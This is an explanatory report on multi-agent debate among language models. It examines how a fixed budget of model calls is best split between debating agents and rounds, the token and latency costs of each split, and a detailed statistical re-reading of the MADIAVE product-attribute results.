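# Splitting a fixed model-call budget between debating agents and debate rounds, and when more debaters lower accuracy

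## What are agents, rounds and a call budget in a debate between models?

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting more accurate answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several model instances, called agents or debaters, answer the same question separately. The agents may be copies of one model or run on different models. Each agent then reads what the others wrote and answers again, and after one or more such passes, a vote picks the final answer. Each pass in which every agent answers once is called a round.

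Each agent makes one request to the model, or model call, per round, so three agents answering twice use six calls. Each call costs money and takes time. A call budget is a fixed number of calls for a question, and within it, adding agents leaves fewer rounds. Test results differ on the best split. In some tests, two agents that compare answers once or twice do best. In others, four or more agents do best, and in some, a plain vote among agents that never read one another's answers does as well as any debate. Most of the tests used models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so their numbers may not carry over to current systems.

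### The standard protocol

The usual form of the method comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023). An invented question shows how it works. A teacher needs 40 pens, already has 7, and can buy more only in packs of 6. How many packs should the teacher buy?

In round 1, three agents each receive the question and nothing else. Agent A subtracts 7 from 40, divides 33 by 6 to get 5.5, and rounds up to 6 packs. Agent B does the same division but rounds down to 5. Agent C overlooks the pens already in the cupboard, divides 40 by 6, and rounds up to 7. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie.

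In round 2, each agent receives a new prompt that contains the other two agents' full replies, including their reasoning, and a request for an updated answer. For mathematics problems, Du and colleagues prompted each agent to answer "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". After reading A's reasoning, agent B replies that five packs would leave the teacher three pens short and changes its answer to 6. Agent C reads that both other agents subtracted the 7 pens, redoes the sum and also changes to 6. Agent A keeps its answer. After six calls, the vote is unanimous and correct.

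If A and C had both moved to 5, the vote would have returned 5, because nothing in the procedure marks A's answer as correct.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* states the procedure more exactly. In a simplified version of its notation, z(i, t) is the complete reply of agent i in round t. In round 1, z(i, 1) depends only on the question. In each later round, z(i, t) depends on the question, agent i's own earlier replies, and every other agent j's reply from the previous round, z(j, t − 1). All agents in a round therefore write at the same time, so B's second reply can draw on A's first reply but not on A's second.

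*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses the same formulation and also describes variants in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' replies, or one central agent collects them.

Copies of one model can disagree because a model normally picks each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) set it to 0.4 rather than zero because ten identical replies would leave nothing to debate. Copies can still disagree at temperature zero. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions at that setting with identical prompts, and their answers differed on 1,048, about 21%. On the rest, all five agreed at the start, so debate had little to change.

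Debate seems to work better when agents see each other's reasoning as well as their answers. When Du and colleagues passed on only the other agents' final answers, accuracy was 63.0% on multiple-choice exam questions and 77.5% on arithmetic. With the reasoning included, it was 71.1% and 81.8%, respectively.

Du and colleagues took the majority answer if the agents still disagreed at the end. They report consensus rates of about 89% on arithmetic, school mathematics and exam questions, so the vote was rarely needed. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three main ways that systems end a debate: taking a majority vote, using a judge, or continuing until no agent objects. Almost all systems also set a maximum number of rounds.

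In the debates this report covers, every agent can change its answer, and the group is looking for one joint answer. AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure in which two sides try to persuade a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned two models opposing answers to a question about a story, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. This kind of debate is meant to help a weaker judge supervise stronger models, and the debaters do not change sides.

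### Voting without debate, and revising alone

Debate without the exchange between agents is independent voting, which most papers call self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a method for a single model. The method prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several replies, and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. It uses the same calls as a debate that stops after round 1. It is the natural baseline for debate because it already includes any benefit that comes merely from asking several times.

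Removing the other agents instead leaves single-agent revision, in which one model repeatedly revises its own answer. In *Self-Refine* (2023), an early version, the model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments. The comments and the rewrite have separate prompts, so one revision can take two calls. Du and colleagues just asked the model to double-check its answer, which takes one call. The call counts below assume one call per revision.

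Bertalanič and Fortuna combined the two ideas to isolate the effect of reading other agents' replies. They ran ten agents for three rounds, but in one condition each agent saw only its own previous answer when revising. That condition used the same number of calls as their debate, thirty, and the same style of revision prompt, so any difference in accuracy should come from the other agents' replies.

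### How papers count rounds

In this report, round 1 is when each agent first answers, independently of the others. An exchange is a round in which agents read one another's answers before answering, so R rounds contain R − 1 exchanges. A budget split has the form agents × rounds, so 3 × 2 means three agents for two rounds, which takes six calls. Independent voting with N agents is N × 1.

Many papers also count the first answers as round 1, including Du and colleagues' paper. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) does so when it compares three agents over three rounds with nine independent votes. The three rounds in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are one first answer and two revisions. In *MADIAVE* (2025), a system that infers product attributes from pictures and text, the first answers are round 1 and the debate runs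 from round 2 to round 5.

Other papers count rounds from zero. Choi and colleagues treat voting as a debate with zero rounds and count only the exchanges. By their definitions, five agents debating for "two rounds" make 15 calls, a 5 × 3 split, whereas the other convention would give 10. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* labels the independent answers round 0. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), which presents a system for turning written problems into optimisation models, uses zero to three debate rounds, with zero meaning no debate.

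How a paper counts rounds can change what its results seem to mean. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two agents reached their highest final accuracy with one round of debate, meaning a single exchange of feedback. The result therefore favours one exchange over several, but a reader who took "one round" to mean the first answers alone would see it as evidence against debate.

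Occasionally the number of calls is unclear even within a single paper. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) has three different models answer, counts those first answers as round 0, and allows up to three rounds of discussion. This implies as many as 12 calls, but the paper gives the number as 3, 6 or 9, depending on how soon the models agree. When comparing papers, it is safer to work out the number of calls than to assume "round" always means the same thing.

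### The first results

Du and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, with a 3 × 2 split. The results of their comparison on three kinds of question are below.

| Method | Calls | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent, one revision | 2 | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Independent voting, 6 × 1 | 6 | 75.0% | 81.0% | 67.0% |
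| Debate, 3 × 2 | 6 | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

Debate scored four to seven percentage points higher than the vote here, using the same number of calls. But each figure comes from about 100 questions and has an error margin of roughly two to five points, so the lead on any one task could be due to chance. Debate also led by five and eight points on two further sets of school mathematics problems. Later tests with equal budgets cast doubt on whether debate has any general advantage over voting.

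The paper is better known for two other results, both on arithmetic. Accuracy kept rising as more agents were added to a two-round debate. It also rose when three agents debated for more rounds, leveling off at around four rounds according to Tillmann's review. These results helped establish the idea that adding either agents or rounds improves debate.

The curves don't show how to divide a fixed budget, because the number of calls grows along each one. At two rounds, every extra agent adds two calls. At three agents, every extra round adds three, so going from one round to four raises the total from 3 calls to 12. Some of the improvement may come simply from making more calls. The curves also come from a 2023 model, so they are best treated as history.

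### Six ways to spend twelve calls

Holding the budget fixed turns the matter into a trade. Twelve calls divide evenly in six ways:

| Split | First attempts | Later rounds | Revised answers | Other agents read per revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6 × 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 × 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 × 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 × 6 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 × 12 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

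The top row is independent voting and the bottom row is single-agent revision. Each row has fewer first attempts and more chances to revise than the row above it. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* as a tradeoff between more independent attempts and greater depth per attempt.

With more first attempts, it is more likely that at least one agent finds the right answer. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 64% with two agents, 78% with three, 87% with four, 95% with six and nearly 100% with twelve. Real agents, especially copies of one model, tend to make the same mistakes, so the true gain is smaller.

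In a 12 × 1 split, a correct answer that only three agents reach will lose to a wrong one that five agents share, and no agent can revise its answer. A later round gives the other nine agents a chance to recognise the better argument. Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not do. They also found debates that settled on a wrong answer, so revision can also make answers worse.

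The split also affects the final vote. Twelve agents cast twelve votes. If two agents still disagree after six rounds, the vote is tied and the system needs another rule to choose an answer. With one agent, the system uses its last answer without a vote. All six splits use twelve calls, but they can process different amounts of text, because an agent that revises has to read more than one that answers from scratch.

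## What does a fixed number of calls leave unequal?

The answers that agents read in later rounds make a debate more expensive, because companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Two splits with the same number of calls can therefore differ widely in tokens, money and time.

### How much the agents read

Suppose every answer is *a* tokens long and N agents debate for R rounds, so the call budget is B = N × R. The agents generate a × B tokens in total, however the budget is split between agents and rounds. The number of input tokens depends on the split and on how much of the debate each prompt includes.

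In one design, each agent reads only the answers from the previous round, its own included. That is N answers, or a × N tokens. The N calls in round 1 have no earlier answers to read, so only the remaining B − N calls carry this cost. The total is:

a × N × (B − N)

For a fixed budget, this is largest when N is half of B, which means two rounds.

In the other design, each prompt contains the whole transcript so far. An agent reads N answers in round 2, 2N in round 3, and so on up to (R − 1) × N in the last round. Adding these up for all N agents gives a × N² × R × (R − 1) / 2, which simplifies to:

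a × B × (B − N) / 2

This total shrinks as N grows, so few agents and many rounds make the most expensive combination. With twelve calls and answers of 300 tokens, the two designs compare as follows:

| Split | Tokens read, previous round only | Tokens read, whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 × 2 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| 4 × 3 | 9,600 | 14,400 |
| 3 × 4 | 8,100 | 16,200 |
| 2 × 6 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
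| 1 × 12 | 3,300 | 19,800 |

The vote involves no reading, but the ranking of the four debates by amount of reading reverses when agents see the whole transcript instead of only the previous round. Two agents debating for six rounds go from reading the least to reading the most. The 6 × 2 debate requires the same amount of reading either way, because its second round has only one earlier round to read.

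*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) converts this reading into the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens. For debates that keep the whole transcript, that number is B + r × B × (B − N) / 2, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in an independent call. With a 100-token question and 300-token answers, r is 0.75, so a 2 × 6 debate uses as many tokens as 57 independent answers and a 6 × 2 debate as many as 39. If the question is long and the answers are short, r is small and the gap in token use between debate and voting narrows.

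### Measured costs

*GroupDebate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the total number of tokens grows. With four rounds, going from one agent to eight multiplied the calls by 8 and the tokens by 36 to 49, depending on the kind of question. With four agents, going from one round to four multiplied the calls by 4 and the tokens by 17 to 29. If we add the written answers and ignore the question, the two formulas above predict factors of 32 and 42 in the first case and 16 and 28 in the second. These predictions are fairly close to the measurements, given that the formulas assume all answers have the same length.

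The same number of calls can use very different numbers of tokens on different questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, a 5 × 3 debate, which makes 15 calls, used as many tokens as about 55 single answers on school mathematics, but only as many as about 21 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a 5 × 3 debate between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, used 19,571 tokens per question, equal to about 22 independent answers.

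Ferreira and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, between a 3 × 3 debate and nine independent votes on 23 small models. The debaters wrote only 1.06 times as many tokens as the voters, but the debate used 3.4 times as many in total because its prompts were roughly ten times as long. The total ratio ranged from 2.3 on arithmetic to 4.1 on writing short biographies. Under the formula, the ratio is at most 3 if agents read only the previous round, but can reach 4 if they read the whole transcript. The ratios above 3 therefore fit the researchers' description of agents rereading a growing transcript.

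Keeping the whole transcript may not be worth the extra tokens. When Liu and colleagues let agents keep only the summaries from the previous round, the debates used fewer tokens and accuracy barely changed.

### Why rounds add more delay than agents

With enough hardware, all the agents in a round can write at once, but the next round cannot start until the slowest agent finishes. If every call takes five seconds, a 12 × 1 vote takes five seconds, a 6 × 2 debate takes ten, and a 2 × 6 debate takes thirty. Adding an agent causes little delay, although a larger group is more likely to include a slow reply.

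Time and token counts can therefore rise by different amounts. In *MADIAVE*, adding a second round made the six tested models take 1.8 to 2.6 times as long, while reported token counts rose by only 12% to 24%.

Ferreira and colleagues' 3 × 3 debates took 1.6 times as long as the nine votes, about 20 minutes per batch of problems instead of 12. The ratio is probably this low because they ran each round for a whole batch together, which kept the hardware busy. For a single problem, on hardware that can run nine calls at once, the debate would probably take about three times as long as the vote.

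### When the transcript no longer fits

Long transcripts can also spoil an experiment by leaving the model too little room to answer. A model's context window limits the combined length of the prompt and reply in each call.

Five of the models that Ferreira and colleagues tested returned empty replies when first run with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. All five reason at great length before answering. The empty replies came without an error message, and the scoring program marked them wrong. In debates between seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the final replies were empty on three of the five tasks.

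In these first runs, debate trailed independent voting by 1.8 percentage points. Leaving out the affected runs cut the gap to 0.3 points, and repeating them with a window of about 131,000 tokens cut it to 0.06 points, effectively a tie. The window setting had caused almost all of debate's apparent weakness.

A different settings error had the opposite effect on the GPQA questions. It limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens per call instead of the intended 40,960. Independent voters often ran out of tokens partway through a derivation. Debaters in later rounds did so less often because they could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. Debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points, but with the full limit it was 0.6 points behind, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

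Which splits risk exceeding the model's context limit depends on what the agents read. If they read the whole transcript, the last prompt contains ten earlier answers in a 2 × 6 debate (two agents, six rounds) and six in a 6 × 2 debate. If they read only the previous round, it contains two and six, respectively. Liu and colleagues got no results from GPT-3.5 on competition mathematics with six agents and three or four rounds because the prompts exceeded its limit. Overlong prompts could also explain a drop in accuracy after adding agents or rounds, so it helps to check whether a test reports how many replies were empty.

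### Other ways to fix the budget

Researchers can fix the budget in other units, and the unit affects which splits appear to use few resources. The table below applies three of them to the twelve-call example, with a 100-token question and 300-token answers. The token and time columns give multiples of the values for a 12 × 1 vote. "Short" means that agents read only the previous round, and "full" that they read the whole transcript.

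| Split | Total tokens, short | Total tokens, full | Estimated running time, short | Estimated running time, full | Rounds to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 × 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 2 |
| 4 × 3 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 3 |
| 3 × 4 | 2.69 | 4.38 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 4 |
| 2 × 6 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 6 |
| 1 × 12 | 1.69 | 5.13 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 12 |

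A budget in calls ignores all of these differences, so it favours splits in which agents read the most text. *MADIAVE* uses calls because tokens are hard to equalise when prompts grow by varying amounts and models reason at different lengths. The paper acknowledges that debate uses extra tokens and leaves users to decide whether they are worth paying for.

A budget in total tokens favours independent voting. Among the debates, it favours 2 × 6 if agents read only the previous round and 6 × 2 if they read everything. A budget in money has a similar but weaker effect, because providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. If reading a token cost a fifth as much as writing one, a 6 × 2 debate would cost about 1.6 times as much as the vote, rather than 3.25 times.

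*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) fixed the number of reasoning tokens, not counting prompts or final answers. Reading therefore uses none of the budget, but each extra call leaves fewer reasoning tokens for the others, so the rule favours a few long calls. In the debates, two agents answered and then criticised each other, sharing a budget that a single agent could use on one answer. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% accuracy and the single agent 29.0%. At 500 tokens, the single agent was slightly ahead, with 39.0% against 38.0%. The models date from 2025, so the single agent may overtake debate at a different budget with current ones.

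Systems with the same reasoning limit can also produce different amounts of reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the requested limit. Several agents under the same limit produced more visible reasoning because they made several calls.

The context window can also serve as the budget. In *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), an agent in a group of N has this many tokens left for reasoning:

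g = W − q − (N − 1) × m − c

Here W is the window, q the length of the question, m the length of one peer's message and c a small fixed overhead. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 100-token question, 300-token messages and an overhead of 50, an agent with one peer has 1,550 tokens left, and an agent with five peers has 350. A fixed window therefore gives small groups an advantage, and voting the largest one, because voters read no messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 comparisons. The gap was largest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones.

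Wunderlich and colleagues used estimated running time, which depends on both arithmetic and memory. A model with P parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs about two operations per parameter for every token:

- Operations for reading = 2 × P × tokens read
- Operations for writing = 2 × P × tokens written

The hardware also has to move the parameters from memory to the processors. It does this once per call for reading, but once per token for writing, since a model writes one token at a time. Calls that run together in a batch share each transfer. If the parameters take up M bytes:

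- Bytes moved for reading = M × calls / batch size
- Bytes moved for writing = M × tokens written / batch size

The reading and writing stages each have two times, which are operations divided by processor speed and bytes divided by memory speed. The hardware computes and moves data simultaneously, so the stage takes the longer of the two times. The estimate is the reading time plus the writing time.

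In the paper's setup, a 70-billion-parameter model runs in batches of 16 calls on eight A100 graphics processors, and the formulas give about 14 microseconds per token read and 176 per token written. Because reading a token takes so much less time than writing one, a 6 × 2 debate uses 3.25 times the tokens of a vote but only 1.23 times the estimated running time. Debate therefore compares much better with voting on estimated running time than on total tokens, and the splits look nearly alike. The estimate leaves out the wait between rounds and the extra memory traffic that long transcripts cause. Wunderlich and colleagues note that their estimates are theoretical and that real running times may differ.

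No single test can equalise everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording six quantities separately: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, the number of independent answers and the use of outside tools. Researchers should also choose which to match before seeing the results. Of nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed, only two enforced a shared limit on a named resource.

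Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a rule for interpreting unequal comparisons. A test can show that debate helps only if the alternative gets at least as much of the resource, but it can show that debate does not help if the alternative does as well with the same amount or less. When calls are equal, voting uses fewer tokens, so a tie or a win for voting would also show that debate does not help on a token budget. If debate wins, the extra tokens might be the reason. The same rule applies when comparing two debates. If agents read only the previous round, a 2 × 6 debate uses about 30% fewer tokens than a 6 × 2 debate, so extra tokens would not explain a win for the 2 × 6 debate.

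## What did a test with at most ten calls find about two agents against five?

Wei-Chieh Huang and Cornelia Caragea of the University of Illinois Chicago built *MADIAVE*, which infers product attributes from pictures and text. They used it to compare debates of two to five agents, with at most ten calls per debate. Two agents scored higher than a larger group at every budget that allows a comparison, but two of the three leads are small enough to be due to chance. Huang and Caragea also claim that debate beats a vote, but they base this on a score that no single debate achieved.

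### The task and the agents

Online shops let customers filter products by attributes such as sleeve style or heel height, but sellers often leave these out of their descriptions. In the test, an agent sees a product's picture, title and category, and picks one attribute's value from a list. For room-darkening curtains, for example, it chooses the location from bathroom, bedroom, garage and kitchen.

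The items come from *ImplicitAVE* (2024). Zou, Samuel and colleagues took listings from an existing collection, deleted every mention of the correct value from the text, and added pictures from Amazon. They then sampled about ten test items for each possible value. Five doctoral students checked the labels, which other models had produced, and accepted 86% of them. Three annotators settled the rest by majority vote. The test set has 1,610 items: 226 on clothing, 317 on footwear, 220 on jewellery and accessories, 390 on food and 457 on household products.

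In the comparison of splits, every agent was a copy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI (2026) scheduled for removal from ChatGPT in February 2026. The agents were not trained on the task and saw no worked examples. The debates followed the standard procedure. From round 2 on, the agents were prompted to reconsider, using the other agents' reasoning as advice.

Huang and Caragea gave every agent's final answer equal weight, but they don't explain how ties were broken or scored. This matters most with two agents, because any disagreement between them is a tie. In one of their examples, one agent called a gold pendant oval and the other called it round, and neither changed its answer in five rounds.

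### Seven splits, three fair comparisons

The table below shows the overall results for the seven splits. The last column converts each percentage into a number of products, to make the size of the differences easier to judge.

| Split | Calls | Accuracy | Correct items (of 1,610) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 86.83% | 1,398 |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 86.90% | 1,399 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 87.39% | 1,407 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 87.42% | 1,407 |
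| 3 × 2 | 6 | 86.77% | 1,397 |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 85.22% | 1,372 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 86.15% | 1,387 |

*MADIAVE* presents this as a test with a fixed budget of ten calls, but only the 2 × 5 and 5 × 2 debates use ten. The others use between four and eight. Reading down the table therefore mixes the effect of the split with the effect of the budget. Six of the seven splits do form pairs with equal calls:

| Calls | Two agents | Larger group | Lead of two agents |
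|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 × 3: 87.39% | 3 × 2: 86.77% | 0.62 points (10 items) |
| 8 | 2 × 4: 86.90% | 4 × 2: 85.22% | 1.68 points (27 items) |
| 10 | 2 × 5: 86.83% | 5 × 2: 86.15% | 0.68 points (11 items) |

Two agents score higher in all three pairs, and in 13 of the 15 comparisons within a product category, all except clothing at six calls and footwear at ten. Extra input text is unlikely to explain this, because if prompts contain only the previous round, as the printed ones do, two-agent debates process less text than larger groups at the same number of calls.

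The 2 × 2 debate scored highest, with only four calls. It beat the 2 × 3 debate by 0.03 points, or about half a product. The table has no other four-call setup to compare it with, because the test didn't include a 4 × 1 vote.

One row doesn't add up. The overall accuracy should equal the average of the five category scores, weighted by the number of items in each category. For the 2 × 5 debate, the printed category scores give:

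(226 × 88.95 + 317 × 81.39 + 220 × 92.27 + 390 × 90.26 + 457 × 85.34) / 1,610 = 87.21

The printed overall figure is 86.83. The totals in the other six rows match their category scores, so this row probably contains a misprint, either in the total or in one of the categories. If the total is wrong, two agents' lead at ten calls grows from 0.68 to 1.06 points, or 17 items. Two agents would then score 87.42%, 87.39%, 86.90% and 87.21% after two, three, four and five rounds, which makes the apparent decline with more rounds less regular.

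### The claim that debate beats a vote

In a separate comparison, Huang and Caragea report 85.68% for a single GPT-4o answer, 86.69% for a vote among ten independent answers, and 87.91% for a 2 × 5 debate. The vote and the debate both use ten calls, so the comparison between them appears fair, and debate scores higher by 1.22 points, or about 20 items.

But the 2 × 5 debate scores 86.83% in the table of splits, and no split there reaches 87.91%. The higher figure comes from taking the best round separately for each category:

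| Category | Items | Best score with two agents | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 226 | 88.95% | 5 |
| Footwear | 317 | 82.71% | 2 |
| Jewellery and accessories | 220 | 93.23% | 2 |
| Food | 390 | 91.04% | 2 |
| Household | 457 | 85.78% | 3 |

The weighted average of these five scores is 87.91%, and all five match the scores that the paper reports for its ten-call debate. To get this result in practice, a shop would have to know in advance to stop after two rounds for boots, three for bed linen and five for shirts. Picking the highest of four scores in each category also favours rounds that scored well by chance, an advantage the vote didn't have because it had only one score per category.

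Debate and the vote are practically tied at ten calls. The lead over the vote shrinks to 0.14 points, or two products, with the 2 × 5 debate's own score, and is 0.52 points, or eight products, with the recomputed score of 87.21%.

The 2 × 2 debate is better evidence for debate. It scored 0.73 points higher than the vote while using four calls instead of ten. However, the difference is only about 12 products, and the vote has only one reported run.

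The same selection may have raised the scores of the other five models in the paper, whose headline debate results are 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than their results after one exchange. Later rounds could also have helped these models, and the paper doesn't report the round-by-round scores needed to distinguish the two explanations.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

For an accuracy p measured on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.87 and n at 1,610, it is about 0.8 percentage points. A score could easily be 1.5 points away from what the same system would get on a much larger set of similar products.

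The error in the difference between two splits is harder to work out. Both splits answered the same items, so an unusually hard set of products would lower both scores. The error therefore depends on how many items one split got right and the other got wrong, which the paper doesn't report. There are two ways to estimate the error without that number.

One estimate uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across many tests and pairs of models, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about as large as that of a single score. Here that is 0.8 points, or 13 to 14 items. This estimate could be too high, because two budget splits using the same model may agree more often than two different models do.

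The other estimate comes from repeat runs in the appendix of *MADIAVE*. Huang and Caragea ran single answers and 2 × 2 debates three times with each of six models:

| Model | One answer | 2 × 2 debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.21 ± 0.47% | 87.52 ± 0.39% | 2.31 points |
| o1 | 84.47 ± 0.49% | 87.77 ± 0.44% | 3.30 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.64 ± 0.43% | 78.58 ± 0.88% | 1.94 points |
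| Llama 3.2 | 76.17 ± 0.53% | 77.97 ± 0.47% | 1.80 points |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 70.66 ± 0.77% | 75.82 ± 1.32% | 5.16 points |
| Phi-3.5 | 46.68 ± 2.66% | 53.92 ± 3.94% | 7.24 points |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure how much the score varied from run to run. The standard deviation for GPT-4o's 2 × 2 debate was 0.39 points, so the difference between two such runs would typically vary by 0.39 × √2, or 0.55 points, which is about nine items. This estimate is probably too low because, as Wang points out, repeating a test on the same questions measures how much a model's answers vary but misses the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

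The standard error of the difference is therefore probably between 9 and 14 items. The leads of 10 items at six calls and 11 items at ten calls are about that size and could easily be due to chance. The recomputed lead of 17 items at ten calls is also less than two standard errors. The lead of 27 items at eight calls is two to three standard errors, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

Five agents scored 15 items higher than four, which is odd if each extra agent makes the group worse. Chance could explain this, as could the missing rule for ties, since four agents can split two against two. The four two-agent rows seem to be one debate scored after each round. If so, a lucky set of first answers would have raised all four scores, and the three leads wouldn't be independent evidence.

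A single run can also be further off than the standard deviations suggest. In the main results, o1 scored 86.27% with one answer, but it averaged 84.47% in the repeat runs. That 1.8-point gap is larger than any of the three leads that two agents had over a bigger group.

The repeat runs give good evidence that one exchange improves on a single answer. All six models gained, and GPT-4o's gain of 2.31 points is about five times the run-to-run variation. Part of this gain may come from using four calls instead of one. The repeat runs include neither a vote nor any debate with more than two agents, so they can't confirm the ranking of the splits.

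### Which answers changed

Huang and Caragea also counted how often agents changed their answers in two-agent debates. Most changes came in round 2, the first exchange. With two copies of GPT-4o, the number fell from about 70 in round 2 to about 20 later. Weaker models changed their answers much more often. Two copies of Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, changed their answers on about 600 of the 1,610 items in round 2 and were still changing about 300 after four exchanges.

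The early changes in answers mostly helped. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.42% after the first exchange, a net gain of about 28 products. By round 3, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the net loss must have been tiny because the overall score barely moved between rounds 2 and 3.

A few attributes account for much of the improvement. On size, where the options are bed sizes such as queen and twin, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27% to 54% over four exchanges. There are only 30 size items, so this is about eight more correct answers, out of a net gain of about 13 in the household category. With debate, Phi-3.5's accuracy on size fell from 38% to 14%.

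In other debates, a stronger model debated with a weaker one, and the weaker one usually gained a lot. When Phi-3.5 debated with Llama 3.2, a stronger model from Meta, Phi-3.5 changed about 800 answers in round 2 and corrected about 500. But Llama's accuracy fell by 11 points on size, 14 on shoulder style and 20 on how curtains attach to a rod. GPT-4o also lost accuracy on some attributes when it debated with Llama, including 3.3 points on the height of a boot's shaft.

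According to the item counts from Zou and colleagues, Llama's three drops amount to only three or four products each, and GPT-4o's drop on shaft height to two. These drops show that a stronger model can pick up errors from a weaker one, but the paper gives no overall accuracy for these mixed pairs.

One of the printed debates shows how this happens. Llama, the stronger model, correctly identified a pair of ankle boots because the shaft stopped just above the ankle bone, while Phi-3.5 answered that they were knee-high. After each model received the other's reply, Llama switched to the wrong answer, now describing the shaft as extending well above the ankle. Phi-3.5 switched to the correct answer, so the two still disagreed.

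### The authors' explanation and advice

Huang and Caragea think that agents give too much weight to what they read. They write that in many cases agents "prioritize the prompt input over their own initial stance", perhaps because their training rewards them for following instructions. An agent that defers like this will accept bad corrections as well as good ones in round 2, and by round 3 there are fewer errors left to correct. The prompt's instruction to treat the other replies as advice may add to the problem.

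They similarly attribute the lower scores of larger groups to redundant and confusing replies. This explanation has less support because they counted changed answers only in debates between two agents, so there is no record of whether agents in groups of four or five made more harmful changes. Research on conformity in larger groups, covered in a later section, tests this more directly.

They recommend using two agents for two rounds, with an optional third round, and adding more agents or rounds only for difficult items. They also suggest stopping once the agents agree, or once another exchange adds too little accuracy to justify the delay. They propose that an agent change its answer only if it can verify the other agent's reasons, and that a stronger model not have to give way to a weaker one without clear evidence, but they didn't test these two changes.

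The differences in accuracy between the seven splits are small, but even if there were none, the split with two agents and two rounds (2 × 2) would be the best choice because it uses the fewest calls. The results give no reason to use ten calls on this task, however those calls are divided. They also don't show whether a vote among three or four independent answers would do as well as the 2 × 2 debate.

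On this task, the choice of model can matter as much as the split. Zou and colleagues got 86.77% from a single answer by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, the same score as the 3 × 2 debate between copies of GPT-4o. On household products, GPT-4V scored 89.93% with one call, about four points higher than GPT-4o's best round of debate. Training on the task can help too. *Correcting to Predict* (2026) reports that a system trained to revise provisional answers scored 88.87% on the same benchmark, higher than any debate in Huang and Caragea's tests.

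## What happens in other tests when agents or rounds are added?

In most tests on other tasks, the best team size was larger than in Huang and Caragea's test. But the gains from extra agents are small and usually require a bigger budget, because each new agent makes its own calls. The effect of adding rounds is more consistent across tests. The first exchange usually brings most of the improvement, and later ones tend to add little or slightly lower accuracy.

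### Four agents on hard exam questions

The test by Wunderlich and colleagues most directly contradicts the preference for two agents. They gave copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model, 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used set of exam questions. They tried twelve splits of two to five agents and two to five rounds, and took a majority vote at the end of each debate.

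A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best debate, with four agents and two rounds, reached 70.0% with eight calls. The best vote among independent answers reached 68.7% with ten calls, and a vote among twenty did no better. In debates, accuracy rose as the team grew to four agents and fell with five. Extra rounds lowered accuracy for two agents and made no noticeable difference for larger teams.

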